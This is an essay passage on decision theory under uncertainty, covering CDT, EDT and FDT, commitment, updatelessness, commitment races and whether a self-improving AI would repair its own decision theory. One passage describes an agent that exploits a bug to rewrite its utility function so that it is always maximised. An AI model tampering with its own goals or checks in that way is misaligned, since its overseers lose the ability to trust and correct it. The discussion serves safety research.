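Some agents might tend to take both boxes when this agent takes one. If they outnumbered the agents who tend to choose as it does, EDT could recommend two-boxing. With d at 0.01 in each direction, 100 more opposed agents than similar ones would cancel out the agent's own 8.8 lives. With more than that, EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that unless an agent has a particular reason to think it is special, it should expect more agents to be like it than opposed to it. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. This second point is weaker than the first, because an agent with no idea which group is larger could expect a difference of zero even if the actual numbers were far from equal. The wager therefore depends on a positive reason to expect similarity. Similar reasoning and evidence provide one,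 although it gets weaker as the other agents become more remote.

Similar agents can also weaken or reverse EDT's recommendation if they have opposed goals. In the charity example, two evil twins, each playing for half the agent's stakes, would cancel out EDT's preference for one box, and a third would reverse it. MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. If such a case involves many agents, more is still at stake under EDT than under CDT, so EDT still decides the choice, but it now recommends two boxes.

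Very large numbers raise a different worry, because a theory that the agent considers almost certainly false can determine what it does. A commenter on MacAskill's post compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money by promising a huge reward that has only a tiny chance of being real. MacAskill answered that anyone who handles such promises by limiting how much value can count should do the same when averaging over theories. An agent that accepts such a limit can prevent a tiny credence in EDT from determining its choices, but it can't then assume that adding more correlated agents will always strengthen the wager.

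An infinite universe might contain infinitely many correlated agents. By ordinary arithmetic, infinitely many people then get the cure whichever choice the agent makes, so EDT seems indifferent. MacAskill and colleagues consider comparing the expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent. EDT's stakes grow without limit as the region expands, while CDT's stay at one life, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough for its recommendation to prevail. But this method can give a different result when the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places. Methods that avoid this problem tend to leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

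### Unsure how to be unsure

An agent may also doubt that averaging is the right way to deal with its uncertainty. On a view called My Favourite Theory, it should follow whichever decision theory it thinks most likely. With 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT, it should therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas averaging favours taking one box by 0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000. An agent unsure which of these rules is right seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, and then another for choosing among those further rules.

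The averaging rule has a causal and an evidential version, which can disagree if the agent's act is evidence about which decision theory is correct. Suppose that two-boxing is worth one million lives according to EDT and three million according to CDT, while one-boxing is worth two million according to both. The agent has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT, but would lower its credence in EDT to 40% on learning that it had taken both boxes. The causal version uses the agent's present credences, so two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives, and the rule recommends taking one box. The evidential version uses the credences the agent would have after two-boxing, so two-boxing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, and the rule recommends taking both.

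In his post, MacAskill accepts that there is a regress but denies that it is vicious. MacAskill and colleagues call it a major challenge and assume for the sake of their argument that it has a solution. One kind of solution they cite is to look for a fixed point, which here means a value that further levels of rules would leave unchanged, not a procedure that would keep itself.

Take a bet that is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. One rule values it at its expected value. A more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the expected value and the worst possible value. Suppose that at every level the agent is equally unsure which rule to use, and applies both to the values from the level below:

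| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |

The values approach one third. The agent can work out this limit and value the bet at one third without ever becoming certain which rule is right.

This works because each rule gives a value between the highest and lowest values at the level below. A rule that always takes the lowest value doesn't meet this condition. If the agent gives such a rule 1% credence at every level, the expected-value rule's figure falls by 1% each time and approaches zero, so the agent ends up valuing the bet as the lowest-value rule does.

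My Favourite Theory can have the same effect. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in My Favourite Theory and 40% in averaging at every level. Because My Favourite Theory is the likelier rule, it always follows itself, and its figure for the advantage of one-boxing is −$1,000 each time. The averaging rule's figure falls from $97,000 to $38,200, then to $14,680, and becomes negative at the seventh level. From then on, both rules recommend taking both boxes. If the credences are swapped, the figures settle above zero and the agent takes one box. The regress ends in both cases, but the answer depends on which rule the agent initially thought more likely.

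One could stop the regress by holding that some rule binds an agent whatever it believes about rules. But a causal decision theorist could then ask why that rule isn't CDT. If it is, the agent should never have hedged.

### Credences and commitments

When an argument partly persuades an unsure agent, the agent changes its credences but needn't replace its criterion or its procedure. It can go on averaging as before, with different weights. It should change the weights according to how well the arguments support each theory. The $979,000 at stake affects how a given credence influences the agent's choice, but it isn't a reason to find EDT more plausible.

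The agent's initial credences still affect its choice after it updates on an argument. Suppose it thinks an argument is 20 times as likely to turn up if EDT is correct as if CDT is. An agent that began with odds of 1 to 10,000 on EDT moves to 1 to 500 and takes one box. An agent that began with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 moves only to 1 to 50,000 and still takes both. Further arguments could lead the second agent to take one box too, unless it started with no credence in EDT.

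While it remains unsure, the agent may also bind itself, and its reason for doing so is instrumental. If a predictor has yet to study it, CDT and EDT both recommend committing to one-boxing, so it needn't settle which is right. They disagree about what to do if the predictor studied it yesterday. In that second case, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.05% in EDT at 7am and commits itself to taking both boxes. At noon, an argument raises its credence in EDT to 5%. By its new credences, taking one box would be $48,000 better, but its commitment still makes it take both. An otherwise identical agent that made no commitment has the same credences at noon and takes one box.

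Agents that hedge between decision theories can act alike even when they disagree strongly about which theory is right. In the standard Newcomb problem, an agent that is 99% sure of CDT and one that is 99% sure of EDT both take only the opaque box. But if the transparent box held $900,000 instead of the usual $1,000, the credence in EDT needed to favor taking one box would fall between theirs, and the two would choose differently.

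## An argument that arrives after the agent has committed itself

An agent binds itself because it expects its later self to have worse incentives. But the later self may also have learned an argument or concept that the agent lacked when it made the commitment.

Suppose a predictor scans two identical CDT agents at 6am and foresees everything they will do. Each can rewrite itself at 7am, and an argument for FDT would convince either of them. One hears the argument at 6:30 and the other at noon.

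| | Accepts at 7am | Installs at 7am | Takes from the 6am predictor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the argument at 6:30 | FDT | One-boxing against every predictor | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Hears the argument at noon | CDT | Son-of-CDT, with its exception for earlier scans | Both boxes | $1,000 |

By the afternoon both agents have heard the same argument, but they still act differently. The argument's effect on the second agent depends on what that agent committed to at 7am. If it committed only to how it would act, it can come to believe FDT and regret the exception for this predictor. If it also committed to how it would respond to arguments, it treats this one as another observation, and its policy is to take both boxes from this predictor whatever it observes.

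Committing early preserves whichever theory the agent holds at the time, so the order matters just as much when the argument favours CDT. An EDT agent that commits itself to one-boxing and then hears such an argument still takes one box, while one that hears the argument first takes both.

### Paying to stop thinking

A CDT agent that foresees a persuasive argument has a reason to avoid it. Suppose it expects k Newcomb problems whose predictors have already made their guesses, and that further reflection has a chance r of converting it to one-boxing. By CDT, a conversion would lose it $1,000 in each problem, so it should pay up to

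r × k × $1,000

to stop reflecting. With 50 problems and a 20% chance of conversion, that comes to $10,000.

This calculation assumes that the agent uses CDT to decide whether to reflect, that a conversion would last through all 50 problems, and that reflection has no other benefits. It also assumes that the agent doesn't treat being persuaded as evidence that the argument is correct.

Adding a single predictor who has yet to study the agent can reverse the result. Conversion would gain $979,000 against her and lose $50,000 against the others. If the agent has no other way to become a one-boxer, it should pay up to 0.2 × $929,000 = $185,800 for the reflection. If it can edit its own code, it can one-box against her without being converted, so it is again willing to pay $10,000 to avoid the argument. Neither calculation depends on whether the argument is good.

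An EDT agent can have the same motive. Suppose reflection might convert it to two-boxing, and the predictors were 99% accurate even about agents who change their minds. Its expected payoff conditional on converting would then be $979,000 lower per problem. With the same k and r, it should pay up to $9.79 million to stop reflecting.

An agent that treats its theory as a fallible belief does a different sum. To keep the stakes equal, suppose the predictors are never wrong and the opaque box holds either $2,000 or nothing. One-boxing is then $1,000 better by EDT and $1,000 worse by CDT. Let c be the agent's credence in EDT, a the chance that reflection would persuade it of EDT if EDT is correct, and b the chance that reflection would do so if CDT is correct. Over k problems, reflection is worth

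k × $1,000 × [c × a − (1 − c) × b].

In the following table, k is 50 and all three agents currently take both boxes. Each expects a 20% chance of being persuaded.

| Agent | c | a | b | Value of reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of CDT | 0 | any | 20% | −$10,000 |
| Unsure, and reflection tends to find the truth | 20% | 80% | 5% | $6,000 |
| Unsure, and persuasion has nothing to do with the truth | 20% | 20% | 20% | −$6,000 |

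The agent that is certain of CDT can only regard its conversion to EDT as a malfunction. No evidence could raise its credence in EDT above zero, so something other than evidence must have changed its mind. It therefore has reason to avoid a philosophy seminar, as it would anything else that might corrupt its beliefs. The agent in the second row would pay up to $6,000 to attend the seminar, because it is four times as likely to be persuaded correctly as wrongly. The agent in the third row would pay to stay away.

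The second agent needs its own assumptions. There must be something for it to be right or wrong about, a dollar must count equally under both theories, and the agent must act on whatever it concludes and trust its later judgement more than its present one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes how such trust is possible. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its current ones as long as it doesn't yet know in detail what they will be, because if it did, it could adopt them now.

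This attitude is sensible, but it is hard to justify from first principles. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, uses "modesty" for the view that even an ideally rational agent may be uncertain whether it is rational. Some philosophers try to derive all the rules of rational belief from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Carr argues that this programme has serious trouble accommodating an agent that doubts its own starting probabilities or its way of updating them.

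### Agents that can change their own goals

The certain agent's reasoning resembles a result about utility functions that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can therefore change its goals whenever it likes. Whether it wants to depends on how it values the future:

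| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its present policy | Gives itself goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Whichever policy it installs | Makes only harmless changes |

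In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent does so and no longer needs to win. A realistic agent foresees that its later self would stop caring about good moves. It judges the resulting losses by its current goals, so it leaves the utility function alone.

The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses optimally by the *original* utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing that policy has a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world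 and keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that don't make its choices worse, for instance to run faster.

The CDT agent with 50 old predictions ahead of it is realistic in this sense, because it foresees how it would choose after converting and judges those choices by its present theory. Everitt and colleagues mention a closer parallel, in which a realistic agent is designed to change its utility function as it learns more about what it should value. Such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The unsure agent in the earlier table avoids this because learning changes its credences but not the rule for using them.

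The analogy fails when predictors can respond to the agent's code. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, which excludes predictors who read its program and fill a box accordingly. Without this assumption, a CDT agent has good reason to replace its decision procedure, as it does before a predictor's visit. Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption is weaker because under it others can still respond to what the agent would do.

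Persuasion also differs from the changes the theorem covers, which an agent makes to itself knowing what they will do. An agent can refuse to install a new theory and still be persuaded of one by an argument whose effect it didn't foresee. Someone who accepts CDT can also discover that it is mistaken, if it is, whereas a utility function in this model is neither true nor false, so the agent can't discover an error in its original one. The theorem therefore explains why an agent might protect its decision theory, but not why it would be right to do so.

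### Insights that the earlier self never considered

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that going updateless doesn't settle what to do about a radically new insight, because the agent hadn't considered the insight when setting its prior probabilities.

Soto sees this as part of a wider conflict between learning and keeping commitments. If Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on the trillionth digit of pi, an agent that works out the digit may no longer pay, but learning mathematics is useful for many other purposes. If the agent knew that its only other use for the digit would be to answer a question on a quiz show, it could plan to calculate the digit for the show and then forget it. Usually it can't predict so exactly what it will need to know. It also can't learn everything and then choose what to disregard, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

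Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information unless some perverse agent would punish it for knowing something. It can learn whatever it likes and respond in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn. He said the conflict is over how far to let later acts depend on later information, and that agents with different priors will answer this differently.

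Yudkowsky's reply works for coins and digits, because the past self could list the possible results and decide what to do about each. It doesn't work as well for a concept the past self lacked, since there may be no fact about what it would have wanted. The past self could have adopted a general instruction, such as to follow any argument that still seems convincing after a week. But to decide whether to adopt it, the past self would have needed to estimate how often such arguments are right, which brings back a and b. A parent certain of CDT would have excluded arguments for one-boxing against old predictors.

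### Commitments that bend

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for an updateless agent to adjust its commitments when it conceives of new possibilities. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies that fit its past actions, it then switches to the one that looks best from that revised prior.

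Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor, which foresees how she will respond and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare even if it dared, and otherwise it dares. Alice therefore commits herself to daring whatever happens, and expects to get 0.

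Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice that there may be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever she would do. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have given at the start to the predictor being crazy. Always daring would then have been worth −10p, and swerving in response to daring −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1 in 10. If p is 1 in 2, for example, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves.

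The agent is still updateless. If she thinks p should have been 5%, she calculates that always daring was worth −0.5, so she keeps daring even though the predictor is already heading straight at her. An ordinary agent would swerve whatever p was.

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's open-mindedness. If p is above 1 in 10, the predictor knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares.

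| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded Alice | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded Alice, with p above 1 in 10 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also define a version that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would let someone exploit the agent. In this game, an agent using that version crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no agent can always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from the revised prior, and they prefer following the policy. When a reader objected that being able to revoke a commitment gives up value, they replied that it gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. By the prior Alice now endorses, she gains more against crazy predictors than she loses against normal ones.

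Crazy predictors are a new possibility for the agent to consider, but an argument for a different decision theory may only change how the agent works out what would follow from a policy. Macé and colleagues take the method for working this out from whichever decision theory the agent already has. They leave open how the agent should respond to newly discovered principles for setting priors, and whether it should be open-minded about its values. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them said that the original idea also included revising the prior through philosophical reflection.

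If the agent that heard the argument for FDT at noon is open-minded only about possibilities and priors, it still uses CDT to evaluate its 7am policy, so it takes both boxes from the 6am predictor. If it is also open-minded about decision theory, it uses FDT, which it now accepts, to work out what policy it should have installed at 7am. Under FDT, that policy is to one-box against every predictor, so the agent takes one box, and the order of events no longer affects its choice. But if its CDT parent had foreseen the argument, it would not have made the agent open-minded about decision theory, because the parent would have expected to lose $1,000.

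*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests a more gradual remedy. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 every week because a single coin toss landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. An updateless agent that pays once will pay every week forever. The essay considers having the agent evaluate its policies from a point in time that moves forward but stays some way behind the present. The agent would eventually accept that the coin had landed tails and stop paying. An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that such an agent has an incentive to make itself more updateless. The reply is that this follows only if the agent trusts its prior. An agent that began by taking many strange worlds seriously has reason to doubt that it should follow that prior forever.

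Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only in certain circumstances. Staying open-minded might take too much computing power. The agent might expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, which is why the CDT agent pays to stop reflecting. Or others might treat it better if its mind were closed, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate.

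### Commitment races

An agent can value reflection and still lose out by taking time for it if others are making commitments in the meantime. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, and so give in to credible threats and make threats they expect to work. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins. Both would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by going first. Becoming updateless is an extreme form of commitment, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

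Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and neither can yet see what the other has done. A driver who commits to daring now gets −10 if the other has also committed and 0 otherwise. A driver who waits expects that the other will commit first and she will have to swerve, which gets her −1. Committing now is therefore better if the chance that the other has already committed is below 10%. If each driver puts that chance at 5%, both commit and both get −10.

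In Kokotajlo's account, what matters is the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from chronological order. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second, even if the rival won't exist for another year. Thinking for longer is therefore risky in itself. The unsure agent that valued reflection at $6,000 should still cut it short if the delay would let a rival extract $10,000.

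Commitments made in ignorance can also clash when nobody meant to be aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have different standards of fairness. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the first system can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67. If the first insists on $50 and the second on $67, each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

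Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents get into commitment races. He would treat an unfair demand as he does in the ultimatum game, accepting it just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it, however early that side committed itself. In the example, the first system would accept the demand for $67 slightly less than 75% of the time, so the second would average just under $50. This is much better than certain war, but the deal fails about a quarter of the time, even though both sides were trying to be fair.

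Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people actually build would. Wei Dai said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had no first-principles derivation either. Another participant pointed out that the policy deters only agents that still respond to incentives. A rival may have committed itself to an unfair demand long ago because it expected most others to give in.

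More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent agent could escape the problem by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitments. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), still lists incompatible demands among the dangers of letting AI systems make credible commitments.

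In a later discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could begin with a limited commitment. It would keep studying cooperation and bargaining in general, but would avoid thinking in detail about what particular rivals might do until it had found a good strategy. It could then hear most arguments about decision theory before binding itself further. The agent probably couldn't keep the two kinds of thinking completely separate, because even elementary game theory would give it some idea of what its rivals will do. Kokotajlo has his own reason to favour caution, because he resolved to be updateless from then on when he first learned about updatelessness, and later wrote that he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

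## An AI expected to work out decision theory for itself

An agent that commits early to a decision theory may shut out a good argument for changing it, but if it keeps thinking, it may lose to a quicker rival. Anyone who builds a self-improving AI therefore has to decide how much of decision theory to settle before switching it on. Eli Tyre asked in *Eli's shortform feed* (a page of short posts on LessWrong) why anyone would need to settle any of it.

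Tyre's question was about the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), which in its early years treated finding the correct decision theory as an important part of building a safe AI. As Tyre understood Wei Dai's explanation, an AI with a flawed theory might give in to threats from agents it never meets, lose commitment races, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. This puzzled Tyre, because the institute expected to build a "seed AI" that would improve itself into a superintelligence by examining its parts, most of which would start out flawed, and replacing them with better ones. He asked why the AI wouldn't also notice that its decision theory made it exploitable, then find a better theory and install it.

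### Which process does the repairing

The AI could repair its decision theory by self-modification, using its current theory to judge each replacement, or by philosophical revision, as the institute's researchers were trying to do. For changes to most other parts of the AI, it matters little which decision theory the AI uses, because CDT, EDT and FDT would all normally recommend, for example, a faster search algorithm. But when the AI evaluates its decision theory, it may be using a flawed theory to look for that theory's flaws.

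Suppose the seed AI starts out with CDT:

| Feature of the seed AI | Would CDT recommend changing it? | Could a philosophical argument lead the AI to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its search algorithm is slow | Yes | No need for one |
| It would defect against copies made later | Yes | Yes |
| It would pay a blackmailer who holds its original code | No | Yes, if the argument persuades it |
| It would not cooperate with a superintelligence beyond causal reach | No | Yes, if the argument persuades it |

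Tyre mentioned both exploitability and cooperation with distant superintelligences. CDT recommends only some of the repairs he had in mind, and once the AI had made those, it would find nothing else to fix.

Yudkowsky had made this point in 2018. He said that decision theory has several fixed points and that CDT develops into the "weirder system" Son-of-CDT rather than into FDT. He compared this with utility functions. An AI with the goal of making paperclips gets better at making them as it becomes more capable, but this gives it no reason to adopt a different goal. Similarly, he said, an AI's designers may want its decision theory to have features that self-improvement won't necessarily produce.

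This answers Tyre only if the AI judges possible changes by its current theory. Wei Dai replied that Tyre might share his own view if Tyre meant philosophical reasoning rather than reasoning through the AI's current decision theory. In that case, Dai thought, the AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself.

### Stuck at XDT

Wei Dai had drawn the same distinction earlier, in response to a claim that highly intelligent agents were very unlikely to come to share the same goals. He thought the claim was too strong.

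He began by noting that choosing a decision theory is similar to choosing ultimate goals, since both are questions about what ought to be the case. He then compared the minds we can observe or reason about clearly: people, animals, narrow AI systems, and idealised maximisers of expected utility. Among these, he saw a clear correlation between being able to improve one's decision theory through philosophical reasoning and tending to choose one's goals that way. The only explanation he could see, other than coincidence, was that a single "philosophical ability" produced both. If so, enough of that ability might lead different agents to the same goals.

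He added that a CDT agent "changing into XDT and then being stuck with that" was not an example of this ability. XDT was his name for the theory a CDT agent would adopt by modifying itself, now usually called Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky had called it a crippled and inelegant form of timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. Wei Dai thought XDT was closer to TDT than CDT was, but still worse than TDT. An XDT agent couldn't trade with agents that lived before it modified itself, or with agents in other possible worlds.

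The correlation is weak evidence for a general philosophical ability, because humans are the only minds on his list that clearly revise both their goals and their decision theories by argument. Perhaps people do both because evolution left them with unclear goals and no fixed decision theory. A mind designed differently might revise only one.

Wei Dai also suggested how philosophical ability could lead to convergence. Philosophers try to avoid arbitrariness, and he thought it not implausible that "the ultimate philosopher" would consider every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

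The same dislike could move an agent away from XDT. A philosopher might find it absurd that the agent's 7am cutoff matters so much, though XDT itself gives the agent no reason to mind.

But avoiding arbitrariness may not lead every philosopher to the same theory. Someone who rejects the 7am cutoff could adopt FDT, but would then have to say which early beliefs an updateless agent should keep using. She could also return to CDT, which has no cutoff because a CDT agent always considers what her present act can affect. Critics find something arbitrary in each theory, and they disagree about which arbitrary feature is worst.

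### Why would an agent with a goal listen?

Another participant in that discussion asked how giving up a goal G1 because it is arbitrary would help an agent achieve G1, if the agent can see that G1 is its goal. The participant suspected that people philosophise about their goals because they can't observe them directly, and that this leads them to mistakenly look for a universal goal.

Wei Dai replied that people have no goals to be unclear about, if a goal means a ranking of well-defined outcomes attached to a decision theory that the person actually runs. Instead, they have habits and vaguely worded values. It isn't clear what it would mean to keep such "pseudo-goals" unchanged while improving oneself, and they don't give people a strong enough motive to resist philosophical arguments. He suggested that perhaps evolution nearly always produces creatures like this, who can acquire real goals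 only through philosophy.

His opponent thought that people do have goals, such as wanting themselves and others to go on living enjoyably, even if they pursue them inconsistently. But the objection was about agents with goals in the strong sense, who would not abandon those goals because of a philosophical argument.

Wei Dai answered that such an agent wouldn't change its decision theory because of a philosophical argument either, and that this might limit its power. His opponent disagreed, saying that a CDT agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem can predict that it would do better with TDT and so switch to it. Wei Dai replied that it would switch to XDT instead. His opponent conceded this but still thought the example showed that goal-driven agents can change their decision theories, because the new theory helps them achieve their goals.

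An agent with a fixed goal can still rewrite its decision procedure, but its current theory determines which rewrites seem to serve the goal. An agent that wants only paperclips could adopt XDT without any interest in philosophy. To go beyond XDT, it would have to care whether its way of estimating a rewrite's value was correct, and wanting paperclips doesn't guarantee that it would.

Someone else suggested designing agents that value rationality for its own sake. They argued that avoiding arbitrariness improves an agent's beliefs and so helps it get what it wants. Wei Dai's opponent agreed that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent achieve its goal, but replied that this is no reason to give up a goal for being arbitrary. An agent could also be designed to value certain features of its own goals, such as their consistency with each other, and would then probably modify itself until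 its goals had those features. But agents could value many different features, and many results would be stable, so such agents wouldn't all end up with the same goals.

Designing an agent to value rationality also leaves its decision theory unsettled. Causal decision theorists and one-boxers would both say they value rationality, but they disagree about which choice it requires.

### Good philosophy and bad philosophy

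In a 2019 comment, Wei Dai wanted a powerful AI to work on philosophy first, because any decision theory that people devise may have flaws. An AI that uses it may cooperate or negotiate badly, or make commitments too slowly, and other agents may exploit this. He therefore thought it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy until the philosophical work gave reason to do otherwise.

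Replying to Tyre, he added that an AI might also get decision theory wrong by doing bad philosophy, and called this a serious risk. He worried less that the AI would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long and so giving that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

Suppose two AIs have $10 to divide. If the first proposes an even split without studying the second closely, the second gains nothing from having secretly bound itself to reject anything below $9, since the first would offer $5 anyway. But if the second expects the first to find the lowest acceptable offer by simulating it, and then to make that offer, the second gains by binding itself this way. The first AI discovers the commitment, offers $9, and keeps $1, so the extra thinking has cost it $4.

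The first AI may later develop an excellent theory of bargaining that explains why it shouldn't have run the simulation, but by then its rival will already have made the commitment. The AI could be at risk while it is still working out its theory, whereas a human philosopher can usually be wrong about Newcomb's problem for twenty years without losing anything, because nobody is basing predictions on her unfinished work.

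Wei Dai's worry led him from decision theory to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he says that he and others made some progress on decision theory but found it very hard to solve completely. He then reasoned that decision theories come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, so it might be very important for AI systems to be good at philosophy. He found almost nobody working on this.

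Wei Dai describes why several people don't make AI systems' philosophical competence their priority. One expects the first advanced AI to gain a large lead and, if its goals are right, to create digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them. Another has an unpublished idea and is fairly sure it will make AI systems philosophically competent. Neither reason convinces Wei Dai that humanity has the problem under control. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

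A commenter on his 2023 post doubted that there was a problem to solve. The commenter suggested that perhaps there is no correct way of doing philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and people make things up based on their assumptions and surroundings. The commenter also thought that people are bad at long abstract chains of reasoning, and that good philosophy needs regular contact with reality, for instance through building a company or an institution.

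Wei Dai accepted that there might be no correct metaphilosophy and wished more people would study that possibility. But he found it hard to see which philosophical questions running a company would clarify. Newcomb's problem supports his doubt, because one-boxers and two-boxers already agree about what would happen if someone ran the experiment. A person could learn from practical experience that she reasons carelessly, but she is unlikely to learn from it whether to take one box or both.

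Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the commenter's doubts. If these questions have no right answers, people can't expect a more intelligent AI to discover them. They would need to decide which ways of handling such questions they endorse before handing over to the AI.

### Delegating a question nobody can answer

In 2012, Yudkowsky argued that having an AI answer a philosophical question its designers couldn't answer themselves would be very unreliable, though not impossible. Some problems are hard because they require too much calculation for a human mind. Factoring a very large number is one example, and anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Philosophical problems, he argued, are hard because we don't know what procedure would produce the right answer. If we did, we could probably work out the answer ourselves with fairly little computing power. He asked readers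 to imagine someone claiming to have a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

Wei Dai found this comment while replying to Tyre and noted that he had argued for the opposite view. Yudkowsky's argument works well against a program meant to calculate the answer by a method its designers wrote down, but it is less convincing against an AI that learns to do philosophy as people do. Nobody gave Spohn a procedure for solving Newcomb's problem, yet he found an argument his colleagues hadn't considered. Designers might reproduce that ability without being able to describe it.

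The AI's developers would still have trouble telling whether they had succeeded. If it concluded that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists would credit its good judgement, while one-boxers would suspect a fault in its training. Wei Dai doubts that AI methods that work for science will do equally well in philosophy. People understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and the two seem to use quite different methods.

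A reader of *on the purposes of decision theory research* pointed out that leaving such problems to a superintelligent AI is also circular, because people would need a safe AI before they could rely on its help. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more hopeful, and predicts that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that shares its makers' goals, will help solve the problem of threats between civilisations before anyone runs large simulations. This would work if the AI could study the problem safely before dealing with any rival, but in Wei Dai's example the AI makes its mistake while studying the problem.

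Yudkowsky gave another reason for designers to study decision theory themselves, even if they plan to build something simple. In his 2018 argument with Cohen about Son-of-CDT, he said that programmers should understand the theory of a program one step more sophisticated than the one they write. He would trust someone who understood quicksort, a sorting algorithm, and chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug, more than someone who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they thought they could understand. Similarly, designers who build a limited CDT agent should know what a better theory would do, so that they know which kinds of thinking to restrict.

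Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, denied that the main reason for the research was to stop people from building CDT into an AI. He was content for an AI to come to reason correctly by accident, provided that the system ended up safe and its designers could still see the features that mattered for safety. His concern was that CDT and EDT both give strange and inconsistent advice, which he took as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, including what makes a decision right. He thought that clearing up this confusion would help explain how optimisation works. On this account, the research would be worth doing even if Tyre's seed AI could repair itself perfectly.

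### Are decision theories like values or like priors?

One commenter on Tyre's question thought that decision theories were probably more like values than like empirical beliefs. Intelligent agents with different values needn't come to agree, and the commenter saw no reason why agents with different decision theories should, since a CDT agent and an EDT agent modify themselves into different kinds of agent.

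Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The reply was that a CDT agent's successor would cooperate with some twins but would still differ from an EDT agent's successor.

The participant who expected more agreement then proposed a comparison with prior probabilities instead. Bayesian agents don't always converge either, but they do within certain classes. An agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it, whatever evidence it sees.

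Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Three agents start with different probabilities that it favours heads, and all watch the same tosses. Each extra head multiplies each agent's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ten more heads than tails multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

| Starting probability that the coin favours heads | After 10 more heads than tails | After 20 more heads than tails |
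|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 37% | 97% |
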